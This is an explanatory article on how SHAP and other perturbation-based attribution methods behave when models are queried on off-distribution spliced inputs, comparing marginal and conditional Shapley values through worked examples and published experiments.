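# Whether SHAP and other perturbation-based attributions stay valid on inputs unlike the training data

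## How perturbation-based attribution works

Perturbation-based attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output by changing or removing parts of the input, running the model again and recording how much the output changes. These parts are called *features*, and they can be columns of a table, patches of an image, words of a text or pieces on a chessboard. The result is an *attribution*, a number for each feature that measures how much the feature contributed to one output of the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give the example of a doctor whose software has diagnosed flu. The doctor also sees a short list of the symptoms that counted for flu (sneezing and headache) and against it (the absence of fatigue), and can then decide whether to trust the diagnosis.

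These methods only need to run the model, without access to its internals, so the same procedure works on a neural network, a forest of decision trees or a commercial system behind a web interface. The model is a function $f$ that takes a complete input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, with one value for each of $n$ features, and returns an output $f(x)$, such as a price or the probability of a class. As a running example, suppose $f$ estimates a person's lung capacity from three columns: height in centimetres, height in inches and age. The data has two height columns because two clinics merged their records.

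### Three choices

There are dozens of such methods, often described in unrelated terms. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) examined 26 of them and found that three choices are enough to specify each one: how it removes features, which model behaviour it measures with those features removed, and how it summarizes the results for a reader. Any option for one choice can be combined with any option for the others, and Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods this way.

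A *removal rule* is the procedure a method uses to simulate the absence of features. The method can set a missing feature to zero or a neutral value, replace it with values drawn from other rows of the data, blur it, use a generative model to fill in something plausible, or train a new model without the feature. Some of these rules remove less information than they seem to. For example, blurring a photograph removes fine detail but leaves a mountain recognisable, so the model still receives information about the supposedly removed part.

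Perturbation-based methods usually measure changes in the prediction, for instance the probability of one class. They can also measure changes in the loss, which is how wrong the prediction is, either on one example or averaged over a dataset. The same feature can get different attributions under these two choices. If a misleading symptom pushes a diagnosis hard in the wrong direction, it gets a large attribution for the prediction and a negative one for accuracy.

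A *coalition* is a set $S$ of features kept at their true values while the others count as absent. Because $n$ features form $2^n$ coalitions, attribution methods need to summarize the model's outputs across them. The summary that requires the least computation removes one feature at a time from the full input and uses no other coalitions. More thorough summaries average over many coalitions or fit a simple model to them.

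Four methods account for most of what follows, and they fall out like this:

| Method | Removal rule | Behaviour watched | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Grey or zero patch | One prediction | Remove one patch at a time |
| Permutation importance | Values shuffled in from other rows | Loss over a dataset | Remove one column at a time |
| LIME | Grey patches in images, random replacement values in tables | One prediction | Linear model fitted to many coalitions |
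| SHAP | Values drawn from the data | One prediction | Shapley value |

**Occlusion** is the oldest way of doing this with deep image classifiers. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used it to test whether their network responded to the object in a photograph or to its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's top label became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible.

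**Permutation importance** goes back to Leo Breiman's 2001 work on random forests. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, extended it to arbitrary models. It scores a column $j$ by shuffling that column's entries among the rows and measuring how much worse the predictions become:

$$\mathrm{VI}_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[L\big(y_i, f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big) - L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

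Here $m$ is the number of rows, $y_i$ is the true answer for row $i$, $L$ is the loss, and $x_i^{\pi,j}$ is row $i$ with its $j$th entry replaced by one shuffled in from another row. The score describes the model's behaviour on the whole dataset, while the other three methods explain one prediction at a time.

**LIME**, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, represents the input as a set of on/off switches, one for each word or each contiguous patch of an image. It switches off random subsets and runs the model on each altered version. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from the switches, giving more weight to versions closer to the original and limiting how many switches can have non-zero coefficients. The coefficients are the attribution. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on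 held-out data. "Posting" was among the words with the most weight, a problem the accuracy figure alone would not have revealed. The word has nothing to do with either subject but occurred in 22% of the training examples, almost always in the atheism class.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced **SHAP** in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP differs from other perturbation-based methods in how it summarizes each feature's influence. It uses a technique from game theory that has since become the most common among these methods.

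### The Shapley value

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how a group of players should divide what they earn together, given what every smaller group could have earned without the rest. For attribution the players are features, and the earnings are the *coalition value* $v(S)$: the output assigned to the model when only the features in $S$ are known. The share of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

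$N$ is the set of all $n$ features, the sum runs over every coalition $S$ that leaves out feature $i$, and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The exclamation mark is the factorial, so $4! = 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1$. The term in square brackets is the change in value from adding feature $i$ to $S$. If the features are added one at a time in random order, the fraction in front is the probability that the features added before $i$ are exactly those in $S$. So $\phi_i$ is the average change in value from adding feature $i$, over all possible orders.

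Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give a small example. A parliament has 100 members. Parties A and B hold 49 seats each, party C holds 2, and a motion needs a majority. Let $v(S)$ be 1 if the parties in $S$ can pass the motion together and 0 otherwise. Any two parties can pass it, but no single party can. The parties can arrive in six orders, and party A turns a minority into a majority in two of them (B, A, C and C, A, B), so its Shapley value is 2/6, or one third. The same count gives B and C one third each, even though C has only two seats. A simpler method, which takes less computation, removes one party at a time from the full set. Whichever party leaves, the other two still have a majority, so all three score zero. Occlusion and permutation importance can likewise give too little credit to features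 that can substitute for one another, which is the main reason to compute the longer Shapley sum.

Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- *Efficiency*: the attributions add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, the output with everything known minus the output with nothing known.
- *Symmetry*: two features that make the same difference to every coalition get the same number.
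- *Nullity*: a feature that never changes the value of any coalition gets zero.
- *Linearity*: if one model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

Lundberg and Lee derive the formula from slightly different conditions. Their "local accuracy" is the same as efficiency. Their "consistency" requires that a feature's attribution not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every coalition. Uniqueness depends on accepting all the conditions. The Banzhaf value, an alternative from the study of voting power, weights every coalition equally and does not satisfy efficiency. In the parliament example, it gives each party one half, so the attributions add up to more than the value of the single motion being shared.

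These axioms constrain only how $v$ is divided among the features, not how $v$ is defined. Nullity, for instance, guarantees an attribution of zero to a feature that never changes the coalition value. A feature that the model ignores may or may not meet that condition, depending on how the coalition values are computed.

### Estimating the sum

Ten features form 1,024 coalitions, twenty form over a million, and the 32 pieces at the start of a chess game form 4.3 billion. Some models allow a shortcut, such as the exact polynomial-time algorithm for decision trees, but in general SHAP has to sample coalitions.

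One way is to take the averaging literally: draw random orders of arrival, record the change in $v$ when the feature's turn comes, and take the mean. Lundberg and Lee offered a second estimator, Kernel SHAP, which needs fewer runs of the model for similar accuracy. It samples coalitions, computes $v(S)$ for each, and fits a linear model with one on/off switch per feature, much as LIME does. The difference from LIME lies in the weights. Lundberg and Lee proved that if a coalition gets the weight

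$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

where $\binom{n}{|S|}$ is the number of coalitions of that size, then a fit to all the coalitions returns exactly the Shapley values. With ten features, a coalition of one has a weight of 0.1 and a coalition of five about 0.0014, seventy times less. Very small and very large coalitions dominate because they come closest to isolating a single feature. The empty and the full coalition get infinite weight, which in practice means that the software forces the fit to match them exactly.

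Each $v(S)$ in this procedure is usually also an average. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (Li and Ting, 2025) describes how it is calculated. The explainer starts with a background set of ordinary rows, overwrites the columns in $S$ with the values from the row being explained, and leaves the other columns unchanged. It then runs the model on every altered row and averages the outputs. With a thousand coalitions and a hundred background rows, one explanation requires 100,000 model runs. Drawing more samples brings the estimate closer to the Shapley value of this $v$, but does not make $v$ itself a sensible quantity.

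### Inputs that cannot occur

Nearly all of those 100,000 runs use rows that nobody collected. The *data distribution* is the probability distribution that the training data came from. It determines how likely each combination of feature values is. An *off-distribution input* has little or no probability under that distribution. Many papers call such an input "off-manifold", because realistic data can be pictured as a thin sheet in a much larger space of possible inputs.

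The lung-capacity model shows how easily splicing leaves the sheet. Let the coalition consist of height in centimetres and age, so that height in inches has to come from some other row:

| | Height (cm) | Height (in) | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row under explanation | 188 | 74 | 41 |
| Row drawn from the data | 157 | 62 | 29 |
| Spliced row given to the model | 188 | 62 | 41 |

Both source rows are ordinary, but the spliced row describes a person who is both 188 centimetres and 62 inches (157 centimetres) tall. No such person exists and no training example resembles one, yet $f$ still returns a number for the row, and that number goes into the average.

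Such contradictions are common. The three columns form eight coalitions, and four of them contain exactly one of the two heights. In those four, every splice is contradictory unless the drawn row comes from someone equally tall. The Shapley formula for height in centimetres has four bracketed terms, each comparing a coalition with that column to the same coalition without it. In each comparison, exactly one of the coalitions contains only one of the two heights, so every term in the column's attribution includes predictions for impossible people.

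Duplicate columns are an extreme case, but ordinary tables contain many milder ones. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out that shuffling pregnancy status to measure its importance, in a model that also uses gender, means evaluating pregnant men as often as pregnant women. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeat two examples from earlier work, retired children and people who finished high school before they were born, and argue that SHAP has the same weakness as permutation importance. Other combinations are merely improbable, and no sharp line separates the improbable from the impossible. The problem comes from dependence between features. If the columns were statistically independent, so that knowing one revealed nothing about the others, splices of real rows would follow the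 data distribution, but columns in real datasets are seldom independent.

### What the model leaves undefined

Withholding a feature instead of splicing does not work for most models, which "cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing input values," as Lundberg and Lee put it. The formula needs $v(S)$ for all $2^n$ coalitions, but the trained model determines only the value for the full coalition, $v(N) = f(x)$. A network with three inputs, for example, requires three numbers, so none can be left blank. Entering zero for a person's height does not mark it as missing, because the model treats it as a height of zero inches.

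Covert and colleagues state that an attribution requires a function that accepts any subset of the features, ignores the values outside the subset, and agrees with $f$ when nothing is missing. Many functions meet these conditions, and $f$ does not determine which one to use. Some early methods trained a separate model for every subset, but this takes $2^n$ models for $n$ features, and only one of them is the model being explained.

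For the coalition of centimetres and age, $v(S)$ could be the output with inches set to a typical 67, the average output over inches drawn from other rows, or the output with inches set to 74, which is what 188 centimetres converts to. The first two treat the columns separately and query the model on people whose two heights contradict each other. The third keeps the heights consistent but uses the centimetres column to fill in the inches column, and researchers disagree about whether an attribution should allow that. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they count the definition of $v$ among the most consequential. Someone has to choose a removal rule before computing any Shapley values, since neither the model nor the axioms determine one.

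## What goes wrong when the model is queried outside its data

Training and testing constrain a model only on inputs that occur in practice. SHAP also uses the model's outputs on spliced inputs, so two models can give the same output on every real input and still get different attributions.

### Same predictions, different attributions

Suppose a table has two yes/no columns, coded as 1 and 0, that always agree because they record the same answer twice. Half of the rows are (1, 1) and the other half are (0, 0). Now consider the models

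$$h(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + k\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

where each number $k$ gives a different model. The bracket is zero on every real row, so all of these models return 1 for (1, 1) and 0 for (0, 0). Nobody can tell them apart by comparing their predictions on real data.

A *marginal Shapley value*, also called an interventional one, comes from drawing the absent features without regard to the known ones, as SHAP does when it splices rows. Explaining the output for (1, 1) takes four coalition values. Where a line of the table lists two inputs, they are equally likely:

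| Known features | Inputs to the model | Outputs | Coalition value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) and (1, 1) | $0$ and $1$ | $\tfrac12$ |
| First | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | $1+k$ and $1$ | $1+\tfrac k2$ |
| Second | (0, 1) and (1, 1) | $-k$ and $1$ | $\tfrac12-\tfrac k2$ |
| Both | (1, 1) | $1$ | $1$ |

Two features can arrive in two orders, so each attribution is the average of two differences:

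$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\Big[\big(1+\tfrac k2\big)-\tfrac12\Big]+\tfrac12\Big[1-\big(\tfrac12-\tfrac k2\big)\Big]=\tfrac12+\tfrac k2$$

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\Big[\big(\tfrac12-\tfrac k2\big)-\tfrac12\Big]+\tfrac12\Big[1-\big(1+\tfrac k2\big)\Big]=-\tfrac k2$$

At $k=0$ the attributions are (0.5, 0), and at $k=4$ they are (2.5, −2). At $k=-1$ the model reduces to $h = x_2$ and they are (0, 0.5). Each pair adds up to 0.5, as efficiency requires, but a reader would conclude that only the first feature matters at $k=0$, that only the second matters at $k=-1$, and that two strong influences nearly cancel at $k=4$. The attributions differ only because the model gives different outputs for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), such as 5 and −4 at $k=4$, and these inputs never occur in the data.

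The example proves that a model's behaviour on real data does not determine its marginal Shapley values, so no accuracy test on such data, however large, can confirm them. It does not prove that any of these numbers is wrong. With $k=4$ the formula is $5x_1 - 4x_2$, and 2.5 is the coefficient 5 times the distance between the feature's value, 1, and its average, 0.5. Someone who wants to know what happens when a technician overwrites one column by hand needs that number. The example also does not show how large $k$ gets in practice. A training procedure that penalises large coefficients would set $k=-0.5$, which splits the weight evenly and gives (0.25, 0.25), but the data do not determine that choice.

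*Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) gives the general argument. If $n$ features depend on only $d$ underlying quantities, apart from a little noise, then real data satisfies $n-d$ equations. In the example, the equation is $x_1 - x_2 = 0$; in the lung-capacity table, height in centimetres equals 2.54 times height in inches. Adding a multiple of such an equation to any input of any model leaves the model's outputs on real data unchanged but changes its outputs on splices.

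Most related columns are not exact copies, so mismatched inputs are rare but possible. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, tested this milder case. They drew two features from normal distributions with a correlation of 0.85 and set the target equal to the first. One model returned the first feature everywhere. Another did the same inside a region holding 99.9% of the data, but added five times the second feature outside it. Both had a test error of zero. They then computed interventional Shapley values, a family that includes the marginal ones, at 500 points. For the unaltered model, the first feature had the larger attribution at every point. For the altered model, the second feature had the larger attribution at more than half of the points, although that model's output does not depend on it for 99.9% of the data.

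This sparse region can matter so much because splices land there far more often than real data does. For two normal features with this correlation, about one in six independently drawn pairs falls in the sparse region, compared with one in a thousand real pairs. Taufiq and colleagues altered the model by hand, so their experiment shows that good test results can hide such a change, but not how often training produces a model like this.

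They also computed *conditional Shapley values*, which draw the absent features from their distribution given the known ones. Even for the unaltered model, which doesn't use the second feature, these values ranked that feature first at more than 30% of the points because the two features are correlated. Their own remedy, which discards inputs outside the region, ranked the second feature first at about 10% of the points for the altered model.

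### Wrong explanations for a trained detector

It is harder to measure how often ordinary training leads to wrong explanations, because nobody knows the correct attribution for most real models. Frye and colleagues therefore generated data for which they knew it. Each of 10,000 points had 20 features and a hidden value of 0 or 1. In 99% of the points, every feature was a noisy copy of the hidden value. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were noisy copies of the opposite value. They made eight such datasets, with noise standard deviations from 0.01 to 0.15, and on each they trained an isolation forest, a common outlier detector built from random decision trees. All eight forests reached 100% accuracy.

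These inputs are outliers because their first five features contradict the other fifteen. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as correct only if those five features had the largest Shapley values. Explanations using marginal Shapley values failed this test a quarter of the time at the lowest noise level and two-thirds of the time at the highest, while those using conditional values failed far less often at every noise level. In one example with a noise level of 0.05, the seventh feature, which is not unusual, received a larger attribution than the second, fourth and fifth.

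To find the cause, Frye and colleagues plotted the forest's outputs on the inputs used in the calculation. They first looked at coalitions containing none of the five contradictory features. The known features in these coalitions agree with one another, so they don't suggest an outlier. The outputs matched those for ordinary points when the absent features came from the correct conditional distribution, but splicing produced a very different distribution of outputs, many of which indicated outliers.

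Suppose the coalition contains ten features, all near 1. Half of the rows available for splicing have a hidden value of 0, so about half of the splices combine ten features near 1 with ten near 0. These splices are already outliers before any of the five contradictory features is added, so adding those features changes the output less and they receive less credit. The outputs were also inaccurate for coalitions that contained all five, where splices scored very differently from actual outliers.

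The test is strict, since a single misplaced feature makes the whole explanation count as wrong. The conditional values also had an advantage they would not have on real data, because Frye and colleagues had written the distribution themselves and could sample from it exactly. The criterion also depends on the assumption that a good explanation should reflect how the data arose. The output plots are still hard to dismiss, because they show the forest's behaviour and do not depend on how the attributions are scored.

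A similar distortion appeared with real measurements. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to tell whether an abalone, a kind of shellfish, was older or younger than the median age, using eight features that included four weights and three lengths. They averaged Shapley values over the dataset to divide the network's accuracy among the features. The marginal version gave one feature a large negative share, as if the network would predict better without it, while the shares under the conditional version were positive. Nobody knows the correct shares for this network, but an animal's weights and lengths are tightly related, so most of the marginal version's splices describe shellfish that could not exist.

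### How different models extrapolate

What a model returns in an empty region depends on the kind of model. Hooker and Mentch compared three kinds in a simulation, and the title of the journal version, by Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021), sums up their diagnosis: *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*. The data had ten features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the answer was

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0\,x_6 + 0.5\,x_7 + 0.8\,x_8 + 1.2\,x_9 + 1.5\,x_{10} + \text{noise}$$

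The coefficients determine the correct ranking, in which the first five features are tied. Hooker and Mentch generated 50 datasets of 2,000 rows each, trained random forests, small neural networks and linear regressions on them, and ranked the features by permutation importance. When all the features were independent, the three kinds of model agreed on the ranking. Then they gave $x_1$ and $x_2$ a correlation of 0.9 and changed nothing else. The linear regressions kept the correct order, but the forests and networks ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above the three other features with the same coefficient, and often above $x_9$, whose coefficient is larger.

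A smaller simulation showed why. The target was $x_1$ plus noise, and $x_2$ was irrelevant but had a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. Real points lay along the diagonal of a square, while the shuffled points filled the whole square, including two corners with almost no real points.

A decision tree predicts by averaging the training rows in the same rectangular cell, or leaf. There are no training rows where $x_1$ is high and $x_2$ is low, so a leaf covering that corner must also cover rows from elsewhere. These may be rows where both features are high, which give a correct high prediction, or rows where both are low, which give an incorrect low one. Lowering $x_2$ therefore changes the predictions of many trees, and the irrelevant feature looks important. The neural networks' average over 100 training runs did not have the same systematic bias, but the predictions of individual networks differed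 increasingly with distance from the data, and permutation importance counts these differences as influence.

Hooker and Mentch also used real data, predicting hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features with a random forest. Temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation importance but low when they trained a new forest after shuffling the temperature column. This comparison is weaker evidence than the simulations because a retrained forest can get much of the same information from related columns, such as the season. Part of the drop in importance would therefore appear even if the original forest extrapolated perfectly.

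The errors can be much larger with regression formulas. Borgonovo and colleagues trained three models on Boston Housing, a dataset from the 1970s with 506 entries, 13 features and an average house value of about 22.5. A linear regression with added terms for the product of each pair of features was the most accurate on held-out data. It explained about 92% of the variance, compared with 85% for a neural network and 80% for a random forest. It also had the most implausible SHAP values. For a house with a market value of 8.8 and a predicted value of 6.0, the property-tax rate received an attribution of 448. One of the predictions used to calculate that attribution was near −1000, even though house values can't be negative.

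An accurate model can produce such numbers because of its product terms. The regression fitted each product to combinations of values that occur together, but splicing multiplies values that never do. The same problem affected permutation importance. The feature for land zoned for large lots ranked first with a score of about 220, but its score fell to 0.72 when Borgonovo and colleagues shuffled it in a way that preserved its relation to the other features. They found that extrapolation had little effect overall for the network and the forest. This is partly because a forest returns averages of training answers, so it can never predict −1000. Its answers can still be wrong within a plausible range, as the corner of the square shows.

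### Images with missing parts

Neighbouring pixels in an image depend on one another so strongly that combining pixels from different images almost always produces an off-distribution input. Frye and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits with 98% accuracy, then replaced the pixels outside each coalition with pixels from other digit images. The spliced images look like scattered fragments of several numerals. The network's outputs became informative only when a coalition contained most of the pixels, so the marginal Shapley values depended mainly on very large coalitions. The marginal attribution maps were faint and spread over the whole digit area, while the conditional maps traced the pen strokes.

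Covering parts of a picture with a plain colour avoids mixing two images but introduces new shapes. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured the effect on ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional image classifier, which slides small filters across the whole picture. They blacked out squares of 16 by 16 pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into everyday categories. With half of each picture covered at random, the predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated categories, such as "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", which a grid of black squares somewhat resembles. Once a quarter of the picture was black, most predictions bore little relation to its contents, and they changed quickly even when the researchers covered the least relevant squares first.

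Covering part of a picture also removes information, which could itself cause errors. Two further experiments by Jain and colleagues count against that explanation. They ran the test on a vision transformer, a network that divides the picture into patches and can process any subset of them, and left out the missing patches instead of covering them. It usually kept its original prediction with large parts of the picture gone, or changed to a related one, such as "sea slug" for a flatworm. They also retrained ResNet-50 on pictures with half of the patches removed at random, and its predictions became much more stable. Retraining could not have helped much if the remaining pixels had held too little information, so the problem was that the original network had never learned to handle black squares.

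The arbitrary choice of colour used to cover removed patches can determine which parts of a picture seem to matter in an attribution. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the same photographs with eight fill colours and compared the highest-ranked patches for every pair of colours. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed only slightly more than random ones would.

A method that searches for the best explanation can also exploit the model's behaviour on unnatural images, without anyone intending it. Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta (2021), in *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe*, looked for a small set of pixels that would preserve a classifier's output when random noise replaced all the others. Their mask $s$ assigns each pixel a number between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it with noise. For a fixed limit on the sum of these numbers, an optimiser adjusts the mask to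 minimise

$$D(s) = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\big(f(x) - f(s \odot x + (1-s)\odot z)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $z$ is noise from a normal distribution fitted to the training data, $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $\mathbb{E}_z$ is the average over many draws of the noise. On handwritten digits and small photographs of animals and vehicles, these masks clearly outperformed LIME, SHAP and several other methods in a common test. The test keeps the top-ranked pixels, randomises the rest and measures how well this preserves the output.

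A year later, Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022), in *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*, re-examined a picture of a bird from that work. All four versions of the optimiser had kept pixels that outlined a bird's head that was not in the photograph. This was possible because the noise filling the removed pixels did not depend on neighbouring pixels. If a mask keeps only some pixels from a uniformly black patch, they form a black shape against the coloured noise, and the optimiser can create different shapes by keeping different pixels. A removal rule that filled the gaps realistically would have made the surrounding pixels black too, and the head would have disappeared.

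Wäldchen and colleagues show only this one picture, so it is unclear how common such drawings are. But the formula gives no reason to expect them to be rare, since it favors any mask that preserves the output, whether the kept pixels are evidence from the photograph or form a new drawing. The masks' high test scores don't rule out that such drawings are common, because the test also fills in the missing pixels with random values.

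People can deliberately make explanations misleading, because a model's outputs outside its data can change without affecting its test accuracy. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) find this weakness in both marginal and conditional Shapley values in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*.

### When the harm is small

Splicing does little damage when the features are close to independent. If the two yes/no columns in the first example were independent, a quarter of the rows would be (1, 0) and another quarter (0, 1). Training would then determine $k$, and ordinary testing would expose errors in it. Weak dependence is often harmless too, given enough data. In Hooker and Mentch's simulation, small samples inflated the importance of even weakly correlated features, but the distortion disappeared at low correlations as the samples grew.

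Strong dependence need not do harm either, if the model extrapolates smoothly and in the right direction. For a linear regression with coefficient $\beta_j$ on feature $j$, Hooker and Mentch prove that the expected permutation importance, averaged over the rows, is

$$2\,\beta_j^2 \times \text{the variance of feature } j$$

This formula does not include the correlation between features. A feature spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so a coefficient of 1 gives an importance of 0.167 whether or not the feature has a near-duplicate.

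This protection requires data that can determine the coefficients. At a correlation of 0.9, the two features still differ in enough rows for a regression to separate their effects. In the yes/no example they never differ, so the models' attributions can be arbitrarily far apart even though all those models are linear.

Neural networks vary more in whether they inflate the importance of correlated features. When Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature simulation at a correlation of 0.9, the importance scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ from their networks and linear regressions stayed close to those for independent features. Only their forests inflated the two scores. But the networks that Hooker and Mentch trained on data from the same formula had also inflated them, so the type of model alone does not determine whether an attribution is reliable.

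Different removal rules give different importance scores even when the model extrapolates perfectly. Borgonovo and colleagues calculated the importance of $x_1$ for the true formula itself, using only replacements that are realistic given the other features. At a correlation of 0.9, the importance was 0.033, compared with 0.167 without that restriction. Extrapolation error cannot explain the gap, because the true formula is correct everywhere. The smaller number measures what $x_1$ adds once $x_2$ is known, while the larger one measures how strongly the formula responds to $x_1$.

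## Choosing the question the attribution should answer

Suppose the lung-capacity model's formula uses age and height in centimetres but not height in inches. Changing only the number in the inches column then has no effect on the model's estimate. A programmer who wants to know about this kind of effect can use marginal Shapley values. A patient's height in inches still reveals a great deal about the estimate, because 74 inches implies 188 centimetres, and a doctor who wants to know how much it reveals can use conditional Shapley values.

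### Two definitions of the coalition value

Let $x_S$ be the known values in a coalition $S$, and let $X_{\bar S}$ be random values for the absent features. The marginal coalition value is

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

where $X_{\bar S}$ follows the absent features' usual distribution, whatever the known values are. The absent features keep their relations to one another but lose their relation to the known ones. The conditional coalition value is

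$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

which averages the output only over inputs that match the known values. The two definitions coincide when the features are independent and generally give different attributions when they are not.

The name SHAP refers to both the conditional and the marginal version. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, found it hard to compute, and approximated it with the marginal version by assuming that features are independent. Most people who run the software therefore get marginal values with a justification written for conditional ones. Gnasso (2026) notes in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* that recent releases of the widely used variant for decision trees also default to marginal values.

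The two yes/no columns from the previous section, which always agree, show what each definition gives up. For the model $h = x_1 + k(x_1 - x_2)$ and the row (1, 1), the conditional calculation uses only real rows:

| Known features | Matching rows | Conditional coalition value |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) and (1, 1) | $\tfrac12$ |
| First | (1, 1) | $1$ |
| Second | (1, 1) | $1$ |
| Both | (1, 1) | $1$ |

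$$\phi_1 = \phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[1-\tfrac12\big] + \tfrac12\big[1-1\big] = \tfrac14$$

The conditional attributions are (0.25, 0.25) for every $k$ because computing them never runs the model on (1, 0) or (0, 1). The marginal attributions varied with $k$. At $k=0$ the model is $h = x_1$, but the second feature still gets half the conditional credit even though the model does not use it.

No attribution formula can avoid this trade-off. At $k=0$ the model does not use the second feature, so an attribution that gives unused features zero and adds up to 0.5 must be (0.5, 0). At $k=-1$ the model does not use the first feature, so the attribution must be (0, 0.5). These two models give the same output on every real row, so an attribution that depends only on real rows must give them the same attribution and cannot satisfy both requirements. An attribution that gives unused features zero must therefore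 depend partly on off-distribution outputs.

### The causal argument for marginal values

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the $k=0$ model as their main example against conditional values. They argue that an attribution should measure what causes the output, and that a program's inputs are the causes of its output. A person's height in centimetres always changes together with their height in inches, but when the two numbers are inputs in separate spreadsheet cells, someone can overwrite one without changing the other.

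Judea Pearl's theory of causation has a notation for this difference. Conditioning on $X_S = x_S$ means observing those values, which also changes what one should expect of related features. Writing $do(X_S = x_S)$ means setting the values by hand, which leaves the other cells as they were. The expected output after setting them is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

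and the right-hand side is the marginal coalition value. The derivation needs no knowledge of how the features affect one another in the world, only that the inputs determine the output. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the software's supposed approximation was the right quantity from the start. They warn against attempts to "improve" it, and name the work of Aas, Jullum and Løland, who in 2019 had proposed better estimates of the conditional version for dependent features.

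Janzing and colleagues' experiments add less than their derivation. In one, they picked four features at random from a dataset of smartphone sensor readings, trained a linear model to predict one from the other three, and repeated this 1,000 times. They compared each attribution with the feature's coefficient multiplied by the feature's difference from its average. For a linear model, that product is the marginal Shapley value, so only sampling error could make the marginal method's results differ from it. The experiment therefore measures how much conditional values differ from marginal ones, and defenders of conditional values already expect a difference.

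One can accept the derivation of marginal values and still object to how it is used. Frye and colleagues argue that running a complex model on spliced data is not a controlled study of how it depends on its inputs, since nothing in training determined its behaviour on such data. The best reply is that the model's behaviour there is still real and can have consequences. If a clinic's staff sometimes enter a height in the wrong column, the deployed model will receive contradictory rows, and its response to them matters. This reply is convincing when the model may receive such inputs, but much less so when someone wants to know why it gave its output for an ordinary patient.

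### Axioms for the model and axioms for the coalition value

Shapley's axioms hold for both definitions, but only as statements about $v$. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) apply the axioms to the model $f$ instead. Nullity then requires that a feature get zero if changing it never changes the model's output. Conditional values fail this requirement, as the $k=0$ example shows. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same failure in a linear model they trained to predict the progression of diabetes in 442 patients. The model used three of the ten available features, yet conditional attributions for the other seven were not zero.

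They also require that raising a feature's value should not lower its attribution if the model's output never falls as that feature rises. Their counterexample is $f = 100x + y$, with three equally common rows: (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The average output is 67.3. Working out the attributions of $y$ for two of the rows gives

| Row | Output | Conditional attribution of $y$ | Marginal attribution of $y$ |
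|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 100 | 16.1 | −0.7 |
| (1, 1) | 101 | −7.9 | 0.3 |

Raising $y$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 but lowers the conditional attribution of $y$ by 24. A reader who took this change as the effect of $y$ would get the direction wrong and overstate the size 24-fold. The attribution does make sense as a measure of the information $y$ carries about the output. The only row with $y=0$ also has $x=1$, so learning that $y=0$ raises the expected output from 67.3 to 100. Learning that $y=1$ leaves open whether $x$ is 0 or 1, and lowers the expected output to 51.

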